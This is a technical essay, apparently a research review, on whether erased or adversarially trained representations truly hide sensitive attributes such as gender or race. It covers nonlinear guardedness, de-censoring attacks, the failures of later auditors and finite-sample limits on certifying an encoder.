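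The proof for the optimal auditor also works for any class that includes the consumer's classifier and its negation, provided that the producer scores auditors by their guesses. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a similar theorem for log loss, showing that a binary classifier's output reveals no more about S than the guarantee on Z allows, but they assume that auditors can output only two fixed probabilities. With that restriction, log loss amounts to counting errors, and the disc and ring would no longer qualify as guarded.

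Classifiers with more than two outputs are harder to control. In an example from the same paper, people form four clusters at the corners of a square, and opposite corners belong to the same group, so the two groups have the same mean. A linear model with four classes can give each corner its own label, and anyone who sees the label knows S. Each score is linear in Z, but picking the highest of the four is not a linear operation.

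Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on biographies, after an eraser had reduced the accuracy of linear gender predictors to within two percentage points of guessing the more common gender. They could still build classifiers with four to eight outputs, designed to reveal gender, whose labels did so almost perfectly. Binary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed far less about gender, so the result is more about what a consumer could do deliberately than about what a typical one would do by accident.

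### More features, same limitation

Adding the feature Z₁² + Z₂² to the disc-and-ring representation lets a linear auditor separate the groups perfectly. Kernel methods extend this idea by applying linear methods to a long, sometimes infinite, list of features φ(Z). A kernel eraser edits φ(Z) so that linear auditors of these features fail.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this still protects only against linear auditors in that feature space. In a variation on the ring, everyone in group 0 is on a circle at squared distance 2 from the centre. Half of group 1 is on a circle at squared distance 1 and the other half is on one at squared distance 3, with everyone spread evenly around their circle. The coordinates, their squares and their product have the same means in both groups, so an auditor that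 is linear in these features learns nothing. But an auditor that uses the same features nonlinearly, by checking whether the squared distance is close to 2, is always right.

Some kernels are rich enough to close this gap in principle. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use the Gaussian kernel, for which two groups have the same mean features only if their whole distributions are the same. The producer must find a Z whose mean features match across groups. Older kernel methods edit φ(Z) instead, which gives new features with equal means, but a nonlinear auditor may still find a difference between the groups in them. Saillenfest and Lemberger search for a projection of Z that brings the groups' mean features together, and Akbari and colleagues train an encoder to reduce a related measure of dependence.

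Both methods aim at full independence, which would defeat the optimal auditor. Training reaches it only approximately, and a small distance between mean features is much weaker evidence of independence than a distance of zero. If the groups occupy alternating stripes far narrower than the width of the kernel, the distance is close to zero, but an auditor that has learned the stripes is always right. Approximate matching may even leave the ordinary means unequal, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies LEACE first. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that an encoder has perfect nonlinear guardedness if it meets certain ideal conditions, including exact independence in the population, but notes that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to meet them.

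### Information that an auditor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors, V. Let h(S | Z) be the probability that an auditor gives to a person's true value of S. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the lowest log loss that any of its members can achieve:

$$H_V(S \mid Z) = \inf_{h \in V} E\big[-\log h(S \mid Z)\big]$$

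H_V(S) is the lowest loss without Z, and the usable information is the reduction:

$$I_V(Z \to S) = H_V(S) - H_V(S \mid Z)$$

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If Z is independent of S, usable information is zero for every class. Guardedness under log loss requires only that it be zero for one particular class. Restricting the class also makes estimation easier, because a sample can give a reliable estimate of usable information if V is not too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers.

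With groups of equal size, the disc and ring contain 1 bit of mutual information about S, but linear auditors can use none of it. Appending the squared distance lets them use the whole bit. Xu and colleagues emphasize that processing can create usable information, even though it cannot create mutual information. They regard this as a virtue of the definition, since the purpose of representation learning is to make information easier to use.

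A certificate that covers only a limited class of auditors has a serious weakness. The bound from the optimal auditor holds however consumers transform Z before classifying, but a certificate for a class V covers a consumer only if the whole computation from Z to the decision belongs to V. Linear guardedness can be a reasonable guarantee when the producer also controls the consumer's software, but it is a poor one for a public release, because a recipient can train a small neural network, which is outside the linear class.

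### An encrypted attribute

A harder test of the idea uses a much larger class of auditors. Suppose an encoder makes a representation that is independent of S and then appends S, encrypted with a public key. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but decrypting requires a private key. The encryption must include fresh randomness for each person, since otherwise an attacker could encrypt "0" and "1" and see which result matches the appended value.

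If the representation is a public-key encryption of S, each encrypted value decrypts to only one value of S, so no representation occurs in both groups and the total variation distance is 1. The optimal auditor, with unlimited computation, recovers everyone's S. But if the encryption is secure, no efficient auditor without the private key does noticeably better than chance. Labelled examples don't help, because anyone with the public key can already generate any number of them.

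Efficient auditors are a better class to defeat than linear ones because an efficient processing step followed by an efficient classifier is still efficient. A consumer without the private key therefore cannot produce a noticeable gap by processing Z efficiently. If they could, their whole procedure would be an efficient auditor for S.

There is a good case for calling a representation private even if it defeats only a limited class of auditors. People routinely rely on encryption to protect medical records, although unlimited computation could decrypt most of them. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography began with the observation that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Anyone who insists that a representation defeat the optimal auditor would, by the same standard, have to reject nearly all encryption in use. The case for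 calling the representation fair is similar, because an indifferent consumer with no practical way to read S cannot make decisions that depend noticeably on it.

One objection to defeating only a limited class of auditors is that anyone who holds the private key can build a classifier with a gap of 1. The guarantee therefore fails against an adversarial consumer who obtains the key or works with someone who has it. Recipients also keep copies of what they receive, so a key stolen in ten years would expose a release made today. And a producer who wanted to protect S would leave it out, because its encrypted form is useless to anyone who does not intend to decrypt it.

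Encryption gives privacy against a recipient for as long as that recipient has no way of getting the key. It is a weaker basis for a fairness certificate, which is supposed to hold for any consumer, including one who intends to discriminate.

Neither argument gives much support to a producer whose only evidence is that several auditors failed. Confidence in encryption rests on a specific mathematical problem that experts have spent decades trying to solve. A neural encoder trained to hide S usually relies on no such problem. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can feasibly edit a representation to stop nonlinear auditors in general without damaging it. They also mention that a representation could encode S cryptographically, but present this as a worst case. A pattern that a linear probe misses may be as easy to find as the ring.

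### Means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law also judges secrecy against a limited attacker. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are insignificant. Authorities decide case by case and must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible or by another person. The evidence can include the model's resistance to state-of-the-art attacks.

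This test measures whether a model reveals its training data, not whether S can be predicted from a released Z, but its standard is a sensible guide to choosing a class of auditors. It would include the auditor that measures distance from the centre, since any competent recipient might train one, so linear guardedness alone would not be enough. It would probably exclude breaking sound encryption by brute force, but not using a key that the attacker already has or could realistically get.

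The recipient's position has since become more important. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had sent shareholders' comments to the consultancy Deloitte with the names replaced by codes, as PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* recounts. The court held that such data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. Chiara (2025) analyses the judgment in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.

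The EDPB used this ruling as the basis for the recipient's perspective in its draft anonymisation guidelines, which were open for consultation until 30 October 2026. By analogy, a hospital that keeps the private key can read the encrypted attribute, but a research group with no way to get the key cannot, so an auditor would have to specify which of them the result applies to.

A claim to defeat a limited class of auditors would also need a date. *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2026) warns that the risk of re-identification may grow as AI and attack techniques develop, and recommends reassessing anonymised datasets periodically. The class of auditors should be reassessed too, but a producer who finds it too small a few years later cannot take back the representations already released.

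## What happened when new auditors examined representations that had passed?

A producer who trains an encoder against an auditor, as Edwards and Storkey did, wants that auditor to score close to chance. That score is not enough for an audit, because a new auditor may still recover the sensitive attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg used this method to train text encoders to suppress demographic attributes. They then trained a separate classifier on the representations, and it recovered a substantial amount of the demographic information. Other groups have since found similar failures with photographs, synthetic shapes, biographies and gene-expression data.

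An auditor can score at chance even when the representation reveals S. One reason is that the encoder adapts to the auditor. Suppose Z is a single number, positive for group 1 and negative for group 0. Once the auditor learns this rule, the encoder can swap the signs, and the auditor is wrong about everyone until it learns the new rule. If this cycle keeps repeating, the auditor's accuracy averages about one half, although Z determines S the whole time. A new auditor trained on the frozen encoder's output would be right about everyone.

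Training can also stop early or get stuck before the auditor finds the best rule its architecture allows. Even a fully trained auditor can fail because its class of rules is too small, as with logistic regression on the disc and ring, or because it was trained on too few labelled people.

A new auditor usually differs from the old one in several of these respects. Its higher score proves that the first result was misleading, but often doesn't show why.

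### De-censoring

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained encoders for a permitted task, such as telling men's faces from women's, while an auditor with two hidden layers tried to predict another attribute, such as race. They then trained a new auditor with the same architecture on the finished encoder's output, using a labelled dataset half the size of the encoder's training set.

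They also developed an attack that they call de-censoring, which has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a separate network to predict S from the raw data X. Somewhere inside this network is a representation, Z′, from which S is easy to read.
2. The attacker trains a one-layer transformation T so that T(Z) is as close as possible to Z′ for the same person.
3. The attacker trains an auditor to predict S from T(Z). For a new person, the attacker needs only Z.

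The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is for encoders that had not trained against an auditor.

| Data and attribute | Constant guess | New auditor | With de-censoring | Ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, age band | 16.0 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| UTKFace photographs, race | 42.5 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| FaceScrub photographs, identity | 1.4 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 33.7 |
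| Places365 photographs, type of scene | 1.4 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
| Tweets, author | 6.9 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Yelp reviews, author | 15.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 33.1 |

Even without de-censoring, the new auditor beat the constant guess on all six datasets, so none of these encoders had really passed. On the health records, training against an auditor had made almost no difference. In 2017, Xie and colleagues had reported much less leakage from this kind of encoder. Song and Shmatikov point out that Xie's group audited the trained encoder with a logistic regression, which is weaker than the network the encoder had trained against.

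De-censoring raised the auditor's accuracy on every dataset, by up to ten percentage points. On FaceScrub, the accuracy was higher than the plain auditor's on the ordinary encoder. T receives only Z, so whatever the auditor found in T(Z) was already in Z. Both attacks used the same encoder and the same labelled people. T makes the auditor one layer deeper, so the class of functions it can represent is slightly larger. The bigger change is probably in the training, because each person now supplies a list of numbers to match as well as a label.

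Song and Shmatikov also tried a second kind of encoder, trained to limit the mutual information between Z and S and to discard information about X in general. De-censoring helped less with these encoders. Accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 54.3% on UTKFace, although it rose from 10.6% to 16.4% on FaceScrub. These encoders were also usually worse at the permitted task.

Giving the auditor more weight during training did not reliably help either, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the new auditor more accurate. A training-time auditor also can't help if S never varies in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and new auditors could predict the race of test images from four groups with 61% to 62% accuracy. That was about the same as when the encoder had seen all four groups.

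Simai and colleagues give a simpler example of information that is still present but harder to use. They took the internal states of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read prompts, and S was whether the prompt was toxic. One existing edit, MiMiC, matches the two groups' means and covariances. New auditors identified toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy from the edited states, compared with 86.8% from the originals. But the edit is invertible, so it removes no information, and anyone who knows it can undo it. After Simai and colleagues undid it, new auditors reached 84.9%. The lower score on the edited states therefore reflected only how hard the auditors found them to read.

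### From a gap of 0.05 to a gap of 0.8

Gitiaux and Rangwala measured a much larger reversal on two synthetic datasets, Swiss Roll and DSprites. Swiss Roll consists of three-dimensional points on two rolled-up sheets, one for each group, and one sheet is a shifted copy of the other. DSprites consists of small black-and-white images, and S is the shape in the image (a square, an ellipse or a heart). The representation has three numbers for Swiss Roll and ten for DSprites.

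They trained each encoder together with a decoder, which reconstructs X from Z, and against an auditor with seven hidden layers. Some auditors used cross-entropy, like Edwards and Storkey's, and others used the group-balanced loss of Madras and colleagues. Afterwards, they tested whether a new classifier could predict S from fresh representations. The figures are medians over 100 runs.

| Data | Auditor's training loss | Gap found by the training-time auditor | Gap found by the later classifier |
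|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | group-balanced | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| DSprites | cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | group-balanced | 0.06 | 0.39 |

On Swiss Roll, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.525, and a gap of 0.79 to almost 0.9. A producer who trusted the first figure would have released a representation from which a recipient could identify most people's group.

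The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference between the two measurements, because several things changed at once. The encoder was no longer adapting, and the later classifier was trained on new data. That classifier also had a different architecture, with four new hidden layers added after the frozen decoder, so it started with layers that were already trained. Measuring the effect of adaptation alone would require training a fresh copy of the original auditor on the frozen encoder with the original data.

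The decoder probably matters a good deal because, like T in de-censoring, it turns Z back into something from which S is easier to predict. If a decoder can rebuild X accurately, an auditor can predict S from Z about as well as from X. On Swiss Roll, the reconstruction errors were 0.09 and 0.02. An encoder that added noise to Z had an error of 1.19, and its two measured gaps differed by only 0.05. Since the groups are visibly different in X, a near-zero gap with accurate reconstruction should have looked suspicious from the start.

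Even a simple auditor trained later can recover hidden attributes. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained an encoder of mouse gene-expression data to predict age while hiding sample attributes such as the source dataset. During training, the auditor's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. Yet a logistic regression trained afterwards on the representations recovered considerable information about them. The regression's balanced accuracy mostly fell, though not steadily, as training put more weight on defeating the original auditor.

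Paul and colleagues suggest the limited capacity of training-time auditors as a possible explanation, but it seems unlikely to be the main one here because logistic regression is about the smallest class of auditor in use. It seems more likely that the encoder adapted to the first auditor or that the first auditor wasn't fully trained. The size of the reversal is harder to judge because they tracked the first auditor's loss and correlations but scored the second by balanced accuracy.

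### A neural network that gets stuck

Freezing the encoder stops it from adapting, but a new auditor can still fail to detect information about S. Akbari and colleagues found an example while testing encoders they had trained to reduce dependence on S. With an encoder of four hidden layers, their neural auditors predicted S no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which classifies a new representation by comparing it with labelled examples, predicted S correctly about 80% of the time.

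They then reduced the number of dimensions in the same representations by searching for functions of Z that correlate strongly with the original data but not with S. This step did nothing to point an auditor towards S, but when they trained the neural auditors again on its output, the auditors' accuracy rose to about that of the support vector machine.

The encoder was frozen throughout, so adaptation can't explain the first result. A shortage of labelled people is also an unlikely explanation, because the support vector machine succeeded. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the neural networks were difficult to train on the original representations. The class of auditors may also have contributed, because a network with the extra step before it can represent functions that the network alone might not. Whatever the explanation, a producer who had tried several neural networks and nothing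 else would have reported a clean representation.

This matters for older results because many studies of erasure used the same auditor, the default neural network in the software library scikit-learn. According to Simai and colleagues, it has a single hidden layer of 100 units. In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger used scikit-learn networks to compare their density-matching eraser with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a network to spread out the representations within each group. They tested the methods on the biographies, encoded by the language model BERT, with gender as S.

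| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Constant guess | 53.5 | 33.5 |

The two density-matching rows use the version that applies LEACE first. Accuracy for FaRM and KRaM is three to five percentage points above the constant guess, which looks like nearly complete erasure.

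Akbari and colleagues tested FaRM, KRaM and several other older erasers with a stronger set of auditors. For each representation, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers from three random starting points and a support vector machine with seven settings, then reported the highest of the ten accuracies. On BERT's representations of the biographies, that accuracy was still 8 points above chance for the best older eraser. On two sets of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for race in the dataset, it was 9 and 12 points above chance. When they fine-tuned BERT for the permitted task first, accuracy for the best older eraser was 12 to 14 points above chance on all three datasets.

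The stronger auditors probably account for a large part of the difference between the two studies, but each group trained its own copies of the erasers and divided the data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the auditors' effect. The experiment in which the score went from chance to 80% is better evidence because all the auditors examined the same representation.

### Erasers that have resisted every tested auditor

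A defender of erasure can reply that these failures occurred with older methods. Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, erases in small steps, and after the last one the best of their ten auditors is close to chance on all three datasets. Akbari and colleagues also tried a neural network with five hidden layers and several random forests as auditors, and these predicted less accurately than the original ten. Late in the process, the five-layer network could hardly fit the labels of the people it was trained on, let alone predict those of new people.

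They take this failure to fit as a sign that the two groups' representations overlap. It counts against one explanation of a low test score, that the network memorized its training examples without learning a general pattern. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the network got stuck during training, since their neural auditors had scored at chance on a representation on which the support vector machine scored 80%.

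The October 2026 eraser by Simai and colleagues keeps more useful information. It trains an encoder and a decoder together. The decoder reconstructs X from Z and the true value of S, so Z doesn't have to encode S. A penalty also discourages dependence between Z and S. On the biographies, a five-layer neural auditor identified gender with 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the same gender, while a classifier still identified profession with 72.3% accuracy.

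Results like these show that ordinary attacks have become much less effective. An indifferent consumer who trains a standard network on such a representation will probably have little opportunity to use S, and a casual attacker may give up. The results also can't be explained by an eraser learning to defeat only the auditor it trained against, because neither method trains against an auditor network and both groups tested the finished representations with new auditor networks.

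They do not give an upper limit on how well the next auditor could do, and no auditor is the strongest in every case. Simai and colleagues tested their erased representations with three more kinds of auditor, including nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar people whose labels are known.

| Auditor | Biographies, gender (%) | Tweets with a mention task, race (%) | Tweets with a sentiment task, race (%) |
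|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |
| Constant guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |

For the tweets in the middle column, where the permitted task is predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, nearest neighbours scored 7.2 points above the constant guess and the neural network 2.8. All the auditors worked on the same erased representation, so the difference comes from the kind of auditor and how well its training went. For the sentiment tweets, the neural network scored highest and nearest neighbours fell below the constant guess, so a producer could not have known in advance which auditor to choose.

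The selection of runs also slightly favours the eraser. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the run with the best trade-off between usefulness and leakage. Within each run they kept the neural auditor's highest accuracy over three restarts, which raises the measured leakage. But a producer who releases the result of a typical run may still see somewhat more leakage than was published.

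### Predicted professions as an audit

The fairness results reported with these erasers provide another test. If a classifier predicts professions from Z at different rates for women and men, its predictions alone reveal something about gender. The optimal auditor's advantage on Z is at least the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in rates over all 28 professions.

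For the density-matching eraser that keeps 50 dimensions, Saillenfest and Lemberger report that these differences sum to 0.29. The distance is therefore about 0.145, and the best guess from the predicted profession alone has a balanced accuracy of about 0.57. Their neural auditor, which used the whole representation, was only 0.6 points above the constant guess. Balanced and plain accuracy are different measures, but they are usually close when the groups are this similar in size.

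The auditor and the profession classifier were both scikit-learn neural networks trained on the same erased biographies. Such a network can evidently find features of Z that are associated with gender when it is trained on profession labels. The auditor, trained only on gender labels, seems to have missed much of the gender information in Z. This suggests a failure of training more than a model class that was too small or a lack of data.

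The same calculation raises a question about Obliviator. After erasing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, Akbari and colleagues report an average difference of 0.0147 per profession, down from 0.0204. Over 28 professions, 0.0147 amounts to a distance of about 0.21, so an auditor could predict gender from the predicted professions alone with a balanced accuracy of about 0.60. This is hard to reconcile with ten auditors scoring close to chance, unless the fairness figure comes from an earlier stage of the erasure. On the tweets with the mention task, the average difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006, as expected if erasure succeeded.

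### The same test with more people

Unlike the comparisons so far, one experiment by Simai and colleagues isolates the effect of the number of labelled people. They used a kernel-based measure of dependence between Z and S instead of a trained auditor, and computed it on people who had not been used for training. They then shuffled these people's S values 500 times, recomputing the measure each time. The test rejected independence if the measure on the unshuffled data was higher than about 95% of the shuffled results.

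They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. With BERT's original representations, the test rejected independence in every sample, even those with only 1,000 people. The table shows how often the test rejected independence after erasure.

| People per sample | Tweets with a mention task | Tweets with a sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
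| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If Z and S were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance at any size. Erasure made the measure of dependence at least 84 times smaller on the mention tweets and at least 67 times smaller on the sentiment tweets, but some dependence remained. The representation, the test and the threshold were the same in every row, so rejections rose because the samples included more people. Someone who ran this test on 1,000 people would have found nothing wrong with a representation that failed in most samples of 5,000 mention tweets.

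## How much can any auditor learn from a finite sample?

When Simai and colleagues tested the erased mention tweets, they detected the remaining dependence on S in most samples of 5,000 people but in none of the samples of 1,000. Although a modest sample can prove that Z reveals S, no sample is large enough to prove that it doesn't unless the producer already knows something about the encoder or the data.

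### Testing one auditor

Suppose a producer has trained an auditor h and tests it on 10,000 new people from each group. It classifies 52% of each group correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.52 and its advantage is 0.04. The standard error is about 0.005 for each group's rate and 0.007 for the advantage, so the auditor's true advantage is probably between 0.026 and 0.054 (a 95% interval).

The lower end is also a lower bound on the total variation distance, because the optimal auditor does at least as well as h. The producer can therefore be confident that Z contains some information about S and that some downstream classifier would have a gap of at least 0.026. The upper end bounds only this auditor's performance. The test works for any distribution of Z and any kind of auditor, but the people in the test set must be a random sample not used to train or choose h.

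Testing many auditors instead of one widens the margin of error only moderately. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured rate is likely to stray from the true one, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 people per group and 1,000 auditors chosen in advance, it gives 97.5% confidence that no auditor's true advantage is more than 0.033 above its measured one. For a single auditor, the margin is 0.019.

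But a certificate has to cover every function of Z. If Z has a million possible values, there are 2 to the power of a million ways to assign them to two groups. The same formula then gives a margin of 8.3, which is useless because an advantage can't exceed 1. A sharper measure of the size of a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, but using it doesn't solve the problem. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) proved lower bounds on the error of any method that uses training data to pick a rule from a class. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size gives a guarantee for every distribution.

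### A million cells

The earlier example of a thousand cells and a hundred labelled people shows that the difficulty is real and not just a weakness of the formula. To measure how severe it can be, suppose an encoder has K equally likely cells. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to define about a million cells. For each cell, a fair coin toss assigns all its members to one of the two groups. The optimal auditor is again always right, so the total variation distance is 1.

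A finite-sample auditor has n labelled people and knows only the results for their cells. The chance that a new person's cell contains none of them is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. In that case, the sample carries no information about the toss that decided the person's group, so any auditor is right with probability one half. If a labelled person does share the cell, the auditor can copy that person's label. The best possible expected advantage is therefore

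$$E[Adv(h_n)] = 1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n$$

where hₙ is an auditor built from n labelled people. For a million cells, this gives:

| Labelled people | New people in unseen cells | Best expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0.632 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.950 |

With 100,000 labelled people, a test on new people would correctly measure an advantage of about 0.095. That figure is not an upper bound on the gap of downstream classifiers, since one of them has a gap of 1. A certificate of the form Adv(h) + ε would need an ε of 0.905 to cover that classifier.

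These figures are averages over all possible results of the coin tosses. For any method of building an auditor, at least one set of results must be at least as bad as the average. A larger network or longer training cannot avoid this, because the argument holds however the auditor uses its sample.

Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for any learning method and any sample size, there are distributions on which the optimal rule is never wrong but the learned rule does hardly better than a coin toss. So no useful upper limit on a learned auditor's error holds for every distribution. Devroye also showed that the bad distribution need not change as the sample grows. For any sequence of margins that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed distribution on which the learned rule's error exceeds the optimal error by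 more than the margin at infinitely many sample sizes.

Cells that contain both groups are harder still. Suppose 60% of the people in each cell belong to one group, so that the total variation distance is 0.2. An auditor with one labelled person in every cell can predict that person's label for everyone else in the cell, and will be right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. This matches the balanced accuracy in the test of 10,000 people per group. The auditor's advantage is only 0.04, but a downstream classifier could have a gap of 0.2. With a million cells, the auditor needs a million labelled people to achieve even this accuracy.

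### A condition on the encoder

A producer can't choose the distribution of people's data but can choose the encoder. Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore turned the argument into a condition on the encoder, using a quantity called the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z:

$$I_{\chi^2}(X,Z) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_z P(z)\left(\frac{P(z \mid x)}{P(z)} - 1\right)^2$$

This measure compares the probability of each representation given a person's data x with that representation's overall probability, then averages the squared relative differences. It is zero if the representation Z is independent of the data X.

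A deterministic encoder always gives the same output for the same input, so P(z | x) is 1 for one cell and 0 for the rest. For a person in cell z, the inner sum is 1/P(z) − 1. Averaging over people multiplies this by P(z), so each cell contributes 1 − P(z) to the total. The K cell probabilities sum to 1, so the total is K − 1, whatever share of people each cell holds.

Their Theorem 2.1 puts a floor under the shortfall of any finite-sample auditor. For every method of building hₙ,

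$$\sup E\big|Adv(h^*) - Adv(h_n)\big| \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{I_{\chi^2}(X,Z)}\right)^n$$

where the supremum is over distributions of people's data and groups. The proof uses the coin tosses. They give a shortfall of (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and replacing K with K − 1 makes the bound slightly weaker. For a million cells and 100,000 people, the shortfall is again at least about 0.905.

The theorem also implies that a producer needs an encoder with no more than about 33,000 cells to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05 with 100,000 labelled people. Even an encoder within that limit may have too many cells, because each mixed cell requires several labelled people.

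Gitiaux and Rangwala proved the theorem only for deterministic encoders and conjectured that it also holds for encoders that add randomness. In the published abstract, they omit this distinction and write that certification from a finite sample is possible "if and only if" the encoder guarantees finite chi-squared information.

The conjecture can't be right in this form. Suppose an encoder outputs a blank for 99% of people, chosen at random, and X itself for the other 1%. If X has K equally likely values, the chi-squared information is 0.01(K − 1), which grows without limit as K does. Under the formula, the best possible guarantee would then be a shortfall close to 1. But no auditor can have an advantage above 0.01, because 99% of each group gets the same blank, and the producer could certify that limit without labelling anyone. Infinite chi-squared information therefore rules out a useful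 guarantee for deterministic encoders, but not for every randomized one.

### Encoders that keep people distinct

An injective encoder maps different inputs to different outputs. If X can take infinitely many values, then so can Z, and for any sample size there is a distribution with far more cells than labelled people. Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that an audit of such an encoder can't have a distribution-free guarantee. The total variation distance can be 1 while a finite-sample auditor's expected advantage is arbitrarily close to zero.

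Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a real encoder has finitely many possible outputs, but a list of 300 numbers with 32 bits each still has 2 to the power of 9,600 possible values. The problem arises whenever an encoder produces many more distinct outputs than there are labelled people, even if it isn't injective. An ordinary neural encoder can easily do that.

An injective encoder reveals nothing about S when X is independent of S, because Z is then independent of S too. The theorem concerns what the producer can guarantee without knowing the distribution of X and S.

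### Why ordinary mutual information does not settle the matter

An audit might not be reliable even if the ordinary mutual information I(X;Z) is finite or small. Two deterministic encoders show why. The first spreads people evenly over 148 cells. The second puts three quarters of people in one cell and spreads the rest evenly over 50 million others. Both have an ordinary mutual information of about 5.0 in natural-log units, but the chi-squared value is 147 for the first and 50 million for the second.

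An auditor with 100,000 labelled people will see hundreds of people in every cell of the first encoder. For the second encoder, suppose the large cell contains the same share of each group and each small cell contains only one group, chosen by a coin toss. The total variation distance is then 0.25, but the labelled people occupy only about one in 2,000 of the small cells, so the best expected advantage is about 0.0001.

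Ordinary mutual information doesn't capture this because a cell's contribution depends on how many people are in it. Spreading a quarter of the population over ten times as many cells adds only about 0.6 (a quarter of ln 10) to I(X;Z), but multiplies the chi-squared information by ten.

Gitiaux and Rangwala make the point with an encoder that has infinitely many cells. Half of all people are in the first cell, a sixth in the second, a twelfth in the third, and so on. Ordinary mutual information is finite, at about 2.05, while the chi-squared information is infinite. Their claim that every finite-sample auditor has an expected advantage of zero in this example is wrong for this distribution, because a single labelled person from the first cell reveals the group of half the population. With 100 labelled people, an auditor knows the group of about 91% of new people. The example does support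 their broader point that finite ordinary mutual information isn't enough for an auditor to succeed, because an auditor would fail if the same encoder were applied to a population spread evenly over a huge number of its cells.

### Estimating the best score without finding the best auditor

A producer may be able to estimate the optimal auditor's score without finding that auditor, and may need far fewer people to do so. With a million cells and 100,000 labelled people, about 5,000 pairs of people share a cell. If each cell contains only one group, both members of every pair have the same S, whereas only about half of the pairs would match if Z were independent of S and the groups were equal in size. Finding that every pair matches would therefore be clear evidence of leakage, although no auditor built from those 100,000 people could expect an advantage above 0.095.

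With a trillion cells, the expected number of such pairs is only 0.005, so there is usually nothing to compare. Consider two populations spread evenly over these cells:

- In population A, a separate coin toss decides each person's group. Z is independent of S, and the total variation distance is 0.
- In population B, one coin toss per cell decides the group of everyone in it. The total variation distance is 1.

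If no two labelled people share a cell, a sample from either population consists of 100,000 different cells and the results of 100,000 independent coin tosses, so no calculation on the sample can tell the two populations apart.

This rules out an informative distribution-free certificate when the number of cells has no limit. Jovanović and colleagues define a practical certificate as a number T, computed from a finite sample, that with high probability is at least as large as the gap of every downstream classifier. It must hold without assumptions about the distribution or the classifier, and it is informative only if it is below 1. If a procedure is valid at least 95% of the time for every distribution, it has to return 1 at least 95% of the time in population B. The two populations give identical samples unless a cell repeats, which happens with a probability of about 0.5%. The procedure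 must therefore also return 1 at least 94.5% of the time in population A, where Z reveals nothing about S. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the encoder to a small number of cells.

Sampling more people doesn't solve the problem in general. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve, for two groups of equal size, is half of one minus the total variation distance between their distributions. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no method of estimating this lowest error has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any sequence of estimates and any bound that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some distribution makes the expected estimation error at least as large as the bound at infinitely many sample sizes. An auditor therefore has no general formula for how close an estimate must be after n people, although some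 estimates do converge to the right answer for every distribution.

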